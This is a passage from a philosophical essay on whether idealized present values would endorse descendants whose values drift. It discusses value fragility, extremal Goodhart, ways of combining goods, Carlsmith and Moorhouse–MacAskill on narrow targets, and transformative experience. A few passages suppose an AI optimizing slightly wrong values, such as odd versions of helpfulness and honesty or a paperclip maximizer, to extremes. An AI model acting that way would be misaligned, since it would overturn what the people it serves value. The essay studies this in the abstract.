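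We could choose E on independent grounds, for example by including my biology. But then the values of uploads might fail merely because they are uploads, since no version of me with a single human body could know what it is like to split into a thousand copies. That seems too strict, for the same reason the limits of my hearing seemed unimportant.

Another option is to leave my upbringing out of E and keep general capacities such as sympathy and reasoning. Tastes in music, food and dress then count as peripheral, since they depend heavily on where people grow up. Unfortunately, views on slavery count as peripheral too. Many slave-owners in 1750 could reason well and had sympathy for their friends and families, and if I had grown up among them, I might have approved of slavery too. So a slave-owning future passes unless upbringing is essential, in which case a taste for foreign food fails.

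The natural reply is that upbringing may change my taste in food but not my concern for other people. I think this is correct, but it puts concern for others into E because a future without it would be unacceptable, and the test was supposed to determine whether such a future is unacceptable. Railton and Lewis make similar choices about what to hold fixed.

The test is still useful when two people disagree about whether a strange future is acceptable, because each can say which fact about themselves would have to change before they wanted it. One may find that she objects only because the future is unfamiliar, while the other may find that he would have to stop caring whether anyone suffers, which is a much better reason to object.

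### Centrality to other commitments

A parent's love for her children may explain why she took a job she dislikes, moved near a good school, gave up smoking and worries about war. If she stopped loving them, much of her life would make no sense to her. If she stopped liking opera, she would only spend a few evenings differently. A value that supports many others is hard to remove without wider damage, which is some reason to think it is core.

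Honesty may play a similar part for whole societies, since friendship, science and trade all depend on people usually telling the truth. We could roughly measure how core a value is by counting the other commitments a person would abandon if she lost it.

Destructive values can be just as central. A man may organize his whole life around a family feud, choosing his friends, his work and even his wife to further it. Without the feud he would hardly know what to do with himself, but we should hope that he loses it. Conversely, most people rarely think about torture, and little in their daily lives depends on opposing it, but they would find a future in which nobody minded it intolerable. Centrality is better evidence about what a person would miss than about which futures deserve approval. The same is true of psychologists' findings about which traits make someone the same person.

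### Chastity in ancient and modern Rome

Sexual morality in Rome has changed enough to test all of these criteria. The Vestal Virgins, priestesses who tended the sacred fire of the goddess Vesta, had to remain chaste for thirty years, and Romans believed the city's safety depended partly on their chastity. In 216 BC, the year Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, the Romans convicted two Vestals of breaking this rule. One killed herself, and the Romans buried the other alive. About two centuries later, the emperor Augustus made a married woman's adultery a public crime, but a husband who slept with a woman he enslaved committed no offence. In Rome today, adultery is not a crime, hardly anyone worships Vesta, and most people would regard the burial as murder.

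Part of this change is in beliefs. Modern Romans also want their city to be safe, but they don't think that a priestess's sex life affects its armies. If we could convince the Romans of 216 BC that there was no goddess to offend, most of their reason for the burial would disappear. Some religious observance may also have helped people cooperate. *Gods are watching and so what?* describes a family of theories in which people who fear that gods punish wrongdoing are more likely to cooperate. Where this is true, courts and police can now deter some of the same wrongdoing, so a society could become less religious without caring less about honest dealing.

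Part of the adultery law also served husbands' desire to know that their heirs were their own children. That desire survives, and paternity tests and contraception now make it much easier to satisfy. People may care less about bloodlines than Augustus did, but the means have changed more than the desire has.

The husband's exemption is harder to explain by false beliefs. Some Romans may have thought enslaved people were inferior by nature, but a master could give up that belief, understand how much an enslaved woman suffered, and still not care very much. People who now think everyone's consent matters seem to have acquired an end he lacked.

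Many Romans also prized sexual modesty, which they called *pudicitia*. To see how much they valued it as an end, we could ask whether a Roman matron would still condemn a secret affair if she believed that no goddess was watching, that pregnancy was avoidable and that nobody doubted who the father was. If she would, she may object to the broken promise, as many modern people would. If she would also condemn an affair that both spouses had agreed to, she probably cares about purity for its own sake.

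*Culture and morality*, an editorial on cross-cultural psychology, describes purity of body and soul as part of a "divinity code", which differs from a community code of duties and an autonomy code of individual rights. Secular Romans today seem to give purity much less weight and rights much more. Present-day evidence suggests that such shifts in weight are common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared norms in 90 societies and found strong agreement about which behaviour is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, but disagreement about how much these faults matter. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more tolerant of vulgarity and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The study can't show what ancient Romans felt, but it makes it plausible that two societies could see an act the same way and still judge it differently.

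The criteria give conflicting results for purity. The matron values it as an end, so it passes that test. It probably passes on recurrence too. Bloom claims that no culture is morally indifferent to infidelity or masturbation, but he offers this as an observation without a count, and Curry and colleagues left chastity and purity for later research. After reflection, many well-informed believers keep the value and many other people drop it. On the inessential-facts test, a secular Roman can easily imagine having grown up devout and prizing chastity, so she should treat the difference as peripheral. A devout Roman may reply that her relation to God is the most essential fact about her. Centrality also varies, since a Vestal's whole life depended on chastity, while very little in most people's lives does today.

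Purity passes several tests but does not look core to most secular people, who live in a society that has largely given it up and do not think this has ruined the future. On the generous standard, purity is therefore peripheral, because their idealized values would approve of a world without it. If every reasonable idealization had to agree, purity would be core if even one devout idealization rejected any impure future.

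Concern for the consent of people of every rank recurs less than purity does, since it seems to have been rare in the ancient world. But most people today, including many devout ones, would give up purity long before they gave up that concern. Being recent or uncommon is weak evidence that a value isn't core, at least when people who have acquired it and understand its history would not go back.

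### Single values or a balance among them?

Losing one value may be tolerable even if losing two is not. These examples don't account for this because they treat values as separate items that we can remove one at a time. Philosophers often list goods in this way, with joy, love and curiosity near the top.

Suppose that an idealization gives a future with joy, love and curiosity a score of 1, a future with only two of them 0.6, and a future with only one of them 0.2. If t = 0.5, none of the three is core, because a future can lose any one of them and still pass. But a future must keep at least two of them to pass, and we would miss this requirement if we examined each value alone. Real scores would depend on how values combine into a total.

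Evidence from psychology also suggests that people may share a set of conflicts between values more reliably than a ranking of them. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between caring for others and advancing themselves. Some conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism, or tradition and hedonism, are also nearly universal. Schwartz and Bardi report that this pattern holds even where groups disagree about which values matter most. In six of their 123 samples, several types of value were not clearly separated, but the two main dimensions were still visible.

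One could infer that a good future must preserve these tensions, since a civilization that always chose novelty over tradition, or the group over the individual, might lose something even if each of its remaining values was one of ours. But the argument from recurrence has the same weakness here as before, because some tensions come only from limited time. An upload with Nora's commitments could send one copy to choir practice and another home to the children. That would end the conflict, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose. Other tensions would remain, because a single mind can't both obey an order and follow its own judgment against it.

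Variety is a more plausible candidate than conflict. A civilization might find the best possible day, with joy, love and curiosity in perfect proportion, and repeat it exactly for a billion years. Every value on the list would be present, but many people would feel that this future had gone badly wrong. They might add variety to the list, but it differs from joy or love because a moment of joy can be good by itself, while variety is a property of how the other goods are arranged over time and across lives.

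Balance and variety cannot be the only core values, because their worth depends on what is being balanced and varied. A civilization that divided its time evenly among a hundred inventive forms of cruelty would have both. A rule that required only joy, meanwhile, would allow a future that repeats one joyful day forever. An idealization that rejects both futures has to take into account which goods a future contains and how they fit together.

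## How much is lost when descendants' values differ slightly from ours?

Counting the values that have changed is a poor guide to how good a future is. A future without variety may score very badly and a future without Bach almost perfectly, although each has lost only one thing we value. It would help to know whether small changes usually have small effects. If the score falls gradually as descendants' values move away from ours, a wide range of change is acceptable, and the threshold t determines where that range ends. If the score collapses after a short distance, almost every changed civilization fails, whether t is 0.1 or 0.9.

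### Minds without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals, and human ways of revising morals, in reliable detail. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy experiences we can't imagine and pursue aims we could never understand. But he thinks we will only get such a galaxy if that inheritance succeeds, and he expects a dull future if it fails.

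Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with almost all of human morality except this desire. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A second imagined mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done either. A third has every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

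Value fragility is the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values yields a future of little or no value. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose omission would have this effect on its own. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists three qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the expected value of the future: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He calls making the list a fool's errand, because nobody knows how the rest of human psychology would shift if one emotion disappeared. He also says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities, which is a fairly tolerant view of descendants who keep all three.

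Yudkowsky argues that descendants could be intelligent and successful without sharing our dislike of repetition. Any intelligent mind has to explore, but a typical maximizer explores only while exploring helps it achieve its goals. A civilization that expects to last a billion years could try a million kinds of day, one after another, in about 2,700 years, and then repeat the best one for all the years that remain. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of our evolution that other minds need not share. A mind without boredom would have no reason, given its goals, to bring it back.

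These examples support the general claim less than they seem to. Each deletes a value completely, and the AI researcher Katja Grace has objected, as Carlsmith reports, that they are very particular ways of being slightly different. Descendants who got bored half as easily as we do would probably change activities less often. Yudkowsky does sometimes generalize. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly, but he would need an argument to support this.

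### Why strong optimization could make small errors large

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument is extremal Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. For example, a school that teaches only what the exam covers can raise its marks while its pupils learn less. The extremal version concerns pushing the measure far beyond its usual range.

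Let U be the value of a future according to idealized present values, and let U′ be its value according to descendants whose values are slightly different. Among familiar futures, U and U′ are correlated. Descendants with great technological power can choose from many more futures, and among these the correlation may fail. If it fails completely, we can infer nothing about a future's U from its having the highest possible U′, and we should expect that future to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter.

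Suppose a good evening needs both pleasure and contact with other people, and its true value is the product of the two. Suppose also that our descendants care only about pleasure.

| Evening | Pleasure | Contact | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Walk with a friend | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Dinner party | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Direct stimulation of the brain | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last option, we would never notice that the descendants' values differ from ours, because they rank the first three evenings exactly as we do. Once brain stimulation is available, they choose it every time. Their contact with friends drops to zero, because it takes time away from the machine and people who value only pleasure have no reason to keep any of it.

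A small difference in values does no such damage if it is small for every future that descendants could reach. Suppose that U and U′ never differ by more than ε, and write f* for the best future according to U and f′ for the best according to U′. Then

U(f′) ≥ U′(f′) − ε ≥ U′(f*) − ε ≥ U(f*) − 2ε

Suppose our best future is worth 1 to us, and the two standards never differ by more than 0.05 on any future. The descendants then rate our best future at 0.95 or higher, and they rate their favourite future, f′, at least as highly because it is the best by their standard. So f′ is worth at least 0.9 to us, however hard they optimize.

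The disagreement about fragility is therefore largely about in which cases descendants' values are close to ours. Parents who teach their children right from wrong only see how the lesson applies to lives much like their own. Parents and children can agree about those lives and still disagree enormously about lives that nobody can lead yet.

Carlsmith does not think the extremal Goodhart argument is airtight, and he wants a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He has since added that the argument seems to depend on a lot of optimization. Human values and paperclips are so different that even a lazy paperclip maker produces almost nothing we care about. But an AI that cared about slightly odd versions of helpfulness and honesty might behave acceptably for a long time unless something pushed it to extremes. He also doubts that every sophisticated agent must optimize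 that hard. An agent might have many motives that don't reduce to one quantity, or it might get 99% of what it wants from very few resources.

### Adding values or multiplying them

How much a future loses also depends on how separate values combine into an overall score. Suppose descendants' world has 90% as much joy as the best future, 90% as much love, and so on for ten values. Averaging the ten scores gives 0.9, while multiplying them gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

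| Future | Average of ten values | Product of ten values |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on each | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 90% on each | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 80% on each | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 50% on each | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 100% on nine, 0% on one | 0.90 | 0 |

At t = 0.5, the future with 90% on each value passes if we add and fails if we multiply. The two methods disagree completely on the last row, which resembles Yudkowsky's examples. When every value declines a little, the multiplied score falls steeply but smoothly. Descendants need about 93% on each value for a product of 0.5, and about 99% for 0.9.

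Adding up the values of different goods seems right when one good keeps its worth without another. If nobody in the future made jokes, a mother's love for her daughter would presumably be worth about as much as before. Adding also suits goods in different people's lives, since a musician's performance doesn't become worse because a stranger failed to prove a theorem.

Multiplying seems right when one good depends on another. Without consciousness there is no joy at all, and love and discovery may lose most of their point. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare this with an individual life. Someone with good health, money and close friends but severe depression may have wellbeing closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. Some moral theories, such as total utilitarianism, also multiply. Total utilitarianism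 counts the number of lives times their average welfare, so even a gigantic civilization can score low if its members feel almost nothing.

Plain multiplication can give the wrong result when scores are negative. A civilization at −0.5 on joy and −0.5 on friendship would score +0.25, even though its people are miserable and hateful. The total also depends on how finely we divide values. If we split love into friendship and romantic love, both at 90%, ten values become eleven and the total drops from 0.35 to 0.31, although nothing about the future has changed.

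We can remove much of the counting problem by taking the tenth root of the product. A future with 90% on each value then scores 0.9, and a future that lacks one value still scores 0. The root never changes which of two futures is better, so we can't decide whether to use it by asking people to rank futures, and have to ask them about risks instead. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Anyone who accepts the score without the root, 0.35, must therefore prefer a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction to a guarantee of the future with 90% on each value.

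Hardly anyone would want that gamble, which is some evidence that plain multiplication is too harsh a description of present values. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Forethought notes in its series, people can think one prospect is better, and hope for it, while thinking it would be wrong to choose it for everyone. But most people would presumably not even hope for a 60% chance of extinction in these circumstances.

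A mixture of the two methods may be more plausible than either. Suppose that a future's value is

V = c × d × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

where c is consciousness, d is variety, and the eight g's are goods such as love, humour and knowledge. Losing humour would then cost one eighth of the value, and losing consciousness or variety would cost all of it. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that some single losses are fatal and others are not. The multipliers are core at every threshold on this idealization, while humour is core only if t is above 0.875. Of course, the formula doesn't tell us which goods deserve to be multipliers. Someone who thinks that a billion identical joyful days are a billion times as good as one would leave variety out altogether.

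Even if the value of a future depends on multiplying the amounts of different goods, caring less about one good is much safer than not caring about it at all. Suppose that the best future divides its resources equally among ten goods, and that a future's value is the tenth root of the product of the amounts spent on each. If descendants spend a tenth as much on friendship as the best future would, and divide the savings equally among the other nine goods, their future has 87% of the best future's value. If they spend a hundredth as much, it has 69%, and if they spend a millionth as much, it still has 28%. The value falls to zero only if they spend nothing on friendship.

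The reassurance fails if the descendants' concept of friendship has changed. They might spend as much as a tenth of their resources on what they call friendship, but mean by it only, say, two minds exchanging many messages. By our standards there could then be no friendship at all, however sincerely they cared about it. This is probably the most worrying kind of slight difference, because the descendants could agree with every word of our list of values.

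### Are other people's values just as dangerous?

Extremal Goodhart applies to any two agents with different values. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who fear AIs' values of treating AIs as alien, when future humans will by default have unfamiliar values too. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith goes further and applies the Goodhart argument to people alive now.

Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to spend one's life in an experience machine, which supplies the feeling of achievement and love without the reality. If they would still think so after reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they are dangerously close to being paperclip maximizers, and that putting them in charge of the universe would destroy almost everything Yudkowsky values.

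Even small differences between people's values can lead to very different ideal universes. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimize suffering. Carlsmith observes that the two groups have the same kinds of bodies, genes and ways of thinking, and even the same blogs, but one group's ideal universe is full of bliss and the other's is empty. Two classical utilitarians might also disagree slightly about which experience is the most pleasant, fill the galaxies with different ones, and each find the other's galaxies nearly worthless. Ordinary selfishness has a similar result, because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

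The same problem applies to one's own future self. Someone can read a book or fall in love and afterwards care about slightly different things. If any difference in values is fatal, the only safe ruler of the universe is oneself at this exact moment. Carlsmith uses "atheism" for this refusal to trust any power except one's own. He doesn't hold this view, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either, but he argues that Yudkowsky's premises lead towards it unless we add something to prevent that.

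If the extension succeeds, the roughly eight billion people alive today would have no shared set of idealized values for descendants to drift away from. Their idealized values would differ so much that a future optimized for any one person's would be nearly worthless by most of the others'. No optimized future would then be endorsed by every idealization. Even if one endorsement is enough, descendants' values would have to be very close to some present person's idealized values, and our grandchildren would have little advantage over a well-designed machine in meeting that standard.

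One could resist the extension by arguing that people would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky emphasizes that reality corrects false beliefs, but that nothing comparable corrects a coherent set of goals. He uses this to explain why an AI's goals could end up anywhere after it reflects, and Carlsmith asks which part of the explanation doesn't apply to humans. Humans do start closer together, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown they start close enough to end up agreeing.

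Carlsmith later separated two claims. The first is that values that differ slightly after reflection lead to very different futures under intense optimization. The second is that slightly different people end up with different values after reflection. The bleak picture of humanity requires both. If only the first is true, people with quite different upbringings may still reach the same values on reflection, and much ordinary value drift is harmless. If only the second is true, people will go on disagreeing but will mostly like one another's futures.

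Another reply, which Carlsmith's cases somewhat obscure, is that many human values refer to other people's values. Sally may want Bob to have a good life by his standards as well as hers. If she ruled the universe, she would have a reason to ask Bob what he wanted, and her ideal future would contain much that he valued. A paperclip maximizer would have no such reason. But this only helps if Sally's concern for Bob survives reflection and is strong enough that she would devote a decent share of the universe to what he values. Descendants who kept this kind of concern for others would be safer for us than descendants who shared our tastes exactly but cared only about themselves.

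Carlsmith himself emphasizes power. In the thought experiment, one person becomes superintelligent, turns their motives into a consistent goal, and rearranges every galaxy to suit it, which is frightening whoever that person is. People today can live alongside neighbours whose ideal universes might horrify them, partly because checks and balances prevent anyone from building one. Even so, he thinks that many humans with that power would create a much better universe than one filled with paperclips.

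He doesn't think that dividing power is enough. A thousand machines that maximize different kinds of office supplies might trade and keep the peace, and the result would still be a universe of office supplies. People who care about good things need enough power to protect them. He later reported a common intuition that having many powerful agents makes value less fragile, but said he had not yet seen a very strong explanation for it.

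A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values made each of us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, because every newborn reduces everyone else's share of power. He doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, although his share would be ten times as large. He also doubted that he would be worse off in a world of 80 billion human-level agents, most of them AIs. He concluded that we should reject or revise any argument that implies population growth is bad, but he allowed that things could go badly if the newcomers were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

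This is a good objection to the idea that every new being with different values is a loss. People trade, invent things and mostly obey the same laws, so a tenth of the previous share in a world twenty times as rich is still twice as much. The objection is weaker against value fragility, because that argument is about what happens when someone can optimize the whole future, and none of the 8 billion people can. The objection also concerns how well one person lives, perhaps for a century. Over a very long period the resources within reach are finite, and once every resource has an owner, a smaller share means fewer resources.

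### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of the futures we might reach achieves most of the attainable value, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to aim for it. They call this view "no easy eutopia", and their argument for it doesn't require a single ruler. Their standard is a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia is at least 90% as good as that, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%. These are close to endorsement thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, with a benchmark slightly below the best attainable future.

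"No Easy Eutopia" tests the view on an attractive world it calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably accept this future at once.

Such a future might still fall far short, and not only because it uses so little of the universe. Its people might own conscious digital minds and treat them as tools, or give them the vote and lose control of society as those minds quickly copy themselves. They might fill space with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friends or, if only pleasure matters, waste resources on rich and varied lives. They might not notice any of these mistakes.

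People with exactly our values could make many of these mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill count preserving early twenty-first-century values as a possible disaster, because it could rule out a vast amount of moral progress. So on their view, preventing drift would not guarantee a high score.

The first model treats a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth even half that much.

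This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A wise and careful society would probably do well on most of them together. At the other extreme, where each future gets the same score on all five factors, about 13% of futures are at least half as good as the one that beats 99.9% of the others. That is nearly nine times as many as when the factors are independent. The model also assumes that the factors multiply, which people who think that goods mostly add up will not accept.

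Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument is about how value grows with resources. On a linear view, value is proportional to the number of good lives. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A society that used all the galaxies might still fall far short, because the best use of matter may be far better than a merely good one. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are all distributed with a few huge cases and many small ones, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the value of experiences is similar. They cite a survey in which over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is rather weak evidence about value, since an experience can be intense without being good.

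An alternative to the linear view is to put an upper limit on value, so that each additional good life adds less than the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this rarely widens the range of futures that come close to the best. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the view evaluates humanity's possible futures almost as the linear view does.

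The limit could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star is worth half of the maximum, and that an equal amount of misery is equally bad. If we total the good and bad things separately, a civilization that fills every galaxy with joy but has one star system's worth of misery scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With slightly more misery, it is no longer mostly great. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the misery hardly matters, and many more futures count as mostly great. But so does a world with a million galaxies of joy and a million galaxies of equal misery, once we add a utopia around one star. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They add that such views can favour extinction if they set no lower limit on how bad things can get.

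"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures satisfy them. The paper concedes that this is unintuitive, since it implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. It suggests that our intuitions mislead us here, much as people think their lives would be nearly perfect if they got one more thing, then get it and want something else.

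The intuition carries more weight than they give it, though, when the question is what present values would endorse. They are asking which moral view is correct, and a correct view could be very demanding. Idealization starts from what people care about, and most people don't seem to care about the twenty-billionth galaxy nearly as much as about the first. If this indifference survives reflection, common-sense utopia scores highly on many idealizations. If it comes from a failure to grasp large numbers, as believers in the linear view may say, reflection would remove it and the score would drop to almost nothing.

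Someone could also be unsure which view to accept. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person divides their confidence equally among three views, a linear one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two limited ones on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just enough for common-sense utopia to count as mostly great. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Other ways of comparing the views, including the two that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider most plausible, give the linear view more influence. They don't claim to have settled which comparison is right.

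A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Future people might likewise aim at the best futures if they agreed about what those were, but the essay gives reasons to doubt that they would. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal, and they have done little moral reflection so far. More reflection could turn slight differences in values into large ones, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People with different values might still trade, which could preserve some of the value that would otherwise be lost.

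After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from below 1% of its potential to between 5% and 10%. An expected value in that range could mean that the future is certain to be mediocre, or that it has roughly a one-in-fifteen chance of being nearly perfect and will otherwise have almost no value. The second possibility fits better if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes.

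## Can values that nobody holds today be endorsed?

Yudkowsky's flawed minds each lack something that people have, such as boredom or an interest in reality. Descendants could also differ from us by valuing something extra, such as an art, a sense or a kind of relationship that no human has ever known. It isn't obvious that this should conflict with idealized present values as a loss would.

### Adding a good and replacing one

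Suppose our descendants can feel electric fields, as some fish do, and have developed an art of shaping them. In one future, the festival, people still have friends, children, jokes and joy. They go to performances together and argue about them on the way home. In another, the hermitage, the art has replaced everything else. Each person spends a lifetime alone with the fields, doesn't miss company, and feels something that isn't joy and that our languages have no word for.

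A toy calculation shows how differently the two futures score. Suppose that present people care about ten goods, that the value of each is the square root of the share of resources spent on it, and that a future's score is the sum of the ten values. Doubling the resources for friendship raises its value by 41%, and the best future divides its resources equally among the ten goods. The festival divides its resources equally among the ten goods and the art, while the hermitage spends everything on the art. The table gives each future's score as a share of the best attainable score.

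| Future | Art counts for nothing | Art counts as much as each old good |
|---|---|---|
| Ten old goods, no art | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Festival | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Hermitage | 0 | 0.30 |

If the art is worthless by our idealized values, the festival wastes an eleventh of its resources and loses 5% of the value. If the art is as good as friendship, a civilization that never discovers it loses the same 5%. So in either case, the festival passes at t = 0.9 and the hermitage fails at t = 0.5.

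The hermitage could still pass if the art were much better than anything we have. For the hermitage to score 0.5, the art would have to yield about 1.8 times as much value as friendship does from the same resources, and for it to score 0.9, about 6.5 times as much. (If the old goods multiply instead of adding, the hermitage scores 0 however good the art is.) So whether the hermitage passes depends almost entirely on how highly idealized values rank art that nobody today has experienced. The festival's score is less sensitive to this, and is at least 0.9 unless the art yields more than about three times as much value as friendship does. Above that, the festival devotes too few resources to the art, and it would score only 0.69 if the art yielded 6.5 times as much value.

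The festival's high scores also depend on two assumptions. The first is that the art harms nobody. Art that used other people's pain as its material would be bad by our values, rather than worthless. The second is that the art takes no more than its share of resources. If the festival spent nine tenths of its resources on the art, and the art were worthless, the festival's score would fall to 0.32.

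### Ideals that we cannot yet reach

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) explains how idealized present values could give weight to an art that nobody alive wants. It begins with the limits of human minds. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophies, and humans can't visualize a sphere in 200 dimensions, so there are probably whole ways of living and feeling that our brains keep us from grasping.

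He then applies Lewis's theory, which ties our values to what we would desire to desire after full acquaintance. Nobody today can be fully acquainted with an art of electric fields, but if we would desire to desire it once we were, it is already one of our values, just as salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water. On this view, people can explore new ways of living without abandoning their present values, because some of their present ideals may lie beyond what their bodies and brains allow.

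The argument shows that an unknown good could be among our values, which is all Bostrom claims, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular one is. The comparison with salt is also imperfect, because we can put salt in water without altering the salt first, while a person would need a new sense organ and new brain tissue before she could be acquainted with the art. If the surgeon also gave her a passion for the art, her later enthusiasm would be mostly a result of the surgery and very little evidence of what she valued before. Lewis's theory gives a clearer answer if the operation only lets her perceive the fields and she responds with the feelings she already had.

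Bostrom makes a related point about personal identity. He thinks a person can survive larger changes when they add capacities than when they take capacities away, as brain damage does, provided that most of her important memories, activities and feelings remain. He recommends exploring in careful steps, drawing on other people's experiences and works of the imagination.

### Asking people who have tried both

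John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. In his view, if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more desirable. Some of our descendants will presumably have lived both with and without the electric sense, so we could let them decide.

Suppose, though, that everyone who moves to the hermitage says it is far better than having friends. L. A. Paul's *The Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a similar situation. You have one chance to become a vampire, and all your friends and relatives have already done it. They tell you that it is fabulous, and that you can't understand why until you become one. Paul's 2019 *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* adds the worry that Dracula's bite may have twisted what they want. If it has, we would expect them to praise being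 a vampire whether or not a vampire's life is any good.

Her realistic example is a woman who is happy without children and thinks of herself as essentially child-free. Suppose all the research shows that people who become parents end up rating parenthood far above their old lives. If she simply maximizes her expected satisfaction, she should replace her present self with one who has different preferences. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul 2019) asks whether, when a person foresees that her preferences will change, rational decisions should depend only on the ones she has beforehand. When we ask what *present* values endorse, we have chosen the earlier preferences, in idealized form, and the later ones can only serve as evidence.

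The philosopher Nicholas Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), which is an even harder case for Mill's test. Aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but lose love, ambition and faith. The changed people think life is far better without rejection and failure, and they try to convert everyone else. They have known both kinds of life, and they all prefer the new one.

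Mill would accept only judges who are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both pleasures. The changed people don't qualify, because they can remember loving someone but can no longer love. Hermits who have lost the capacity for friendship don't qualify either. People at the festival do, because they still enjoy dinner with friends and can compare it with an evening of electric art. So some people can fairly judge a new value when it is added to old ones, but usually nobody can when it replaces them.

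### Judging an experience before having it

Paul's main argument is that people can't assess some experiences beforehand, even with perfect testimony. She calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned in any other way, and changes what you most care about. Someone who knows pineapple but has never tasted durian can't say which taste she prefers. This hardly matters when she is choosing breakfast, but the same problem matters a great deal to someone born deaf who has built his life in the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. Paul thinks he can't assign a value to hearing before he hears. If she is right, people today can't assign a value to the electric sense, and the right-hand column of the table is guesswork.

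Several philosophers think that L. A. Paul overstates how little we can know. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that new experiences often resemble familiar ones enough for us to estimate how much we would like them. An art of electric fields would presumably have rhythm, surprise and difficulty, so a lover of Bach could use those similarities to guess whether they would enjoy it. They also imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe, and it seems rational to look. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* notes that arguments from resemblance are weakest when someone gains a whole new sense, as in the electric-field example.

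Paul's reply to the mystery box is that people who rely on it aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for them, which an authentic choice about one's own life requires. This reply is much weaker when the lives are our descendants'. Someone who endorses the festival is judging whether a world in which other people have the electric sense is good enough, not choosing to have it herself. She can do that without knowing how it feels, much as a parent who can't read music can be glad that her daughter plays the violin. The parent still needs some reason to trust her daughter's enthusiasm, and the vampire case shows that enthusiasm alone isn't enough.

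Paul suggests that we choose such experiences to discover what they are like. Curiosity is a widely shared value, so it gives us a reason to welcome new values in general. But according to the encyclopedia, it can't help anyone decide between two transformations. The festival, the hermitage and the body snatchers would all reveal something new.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

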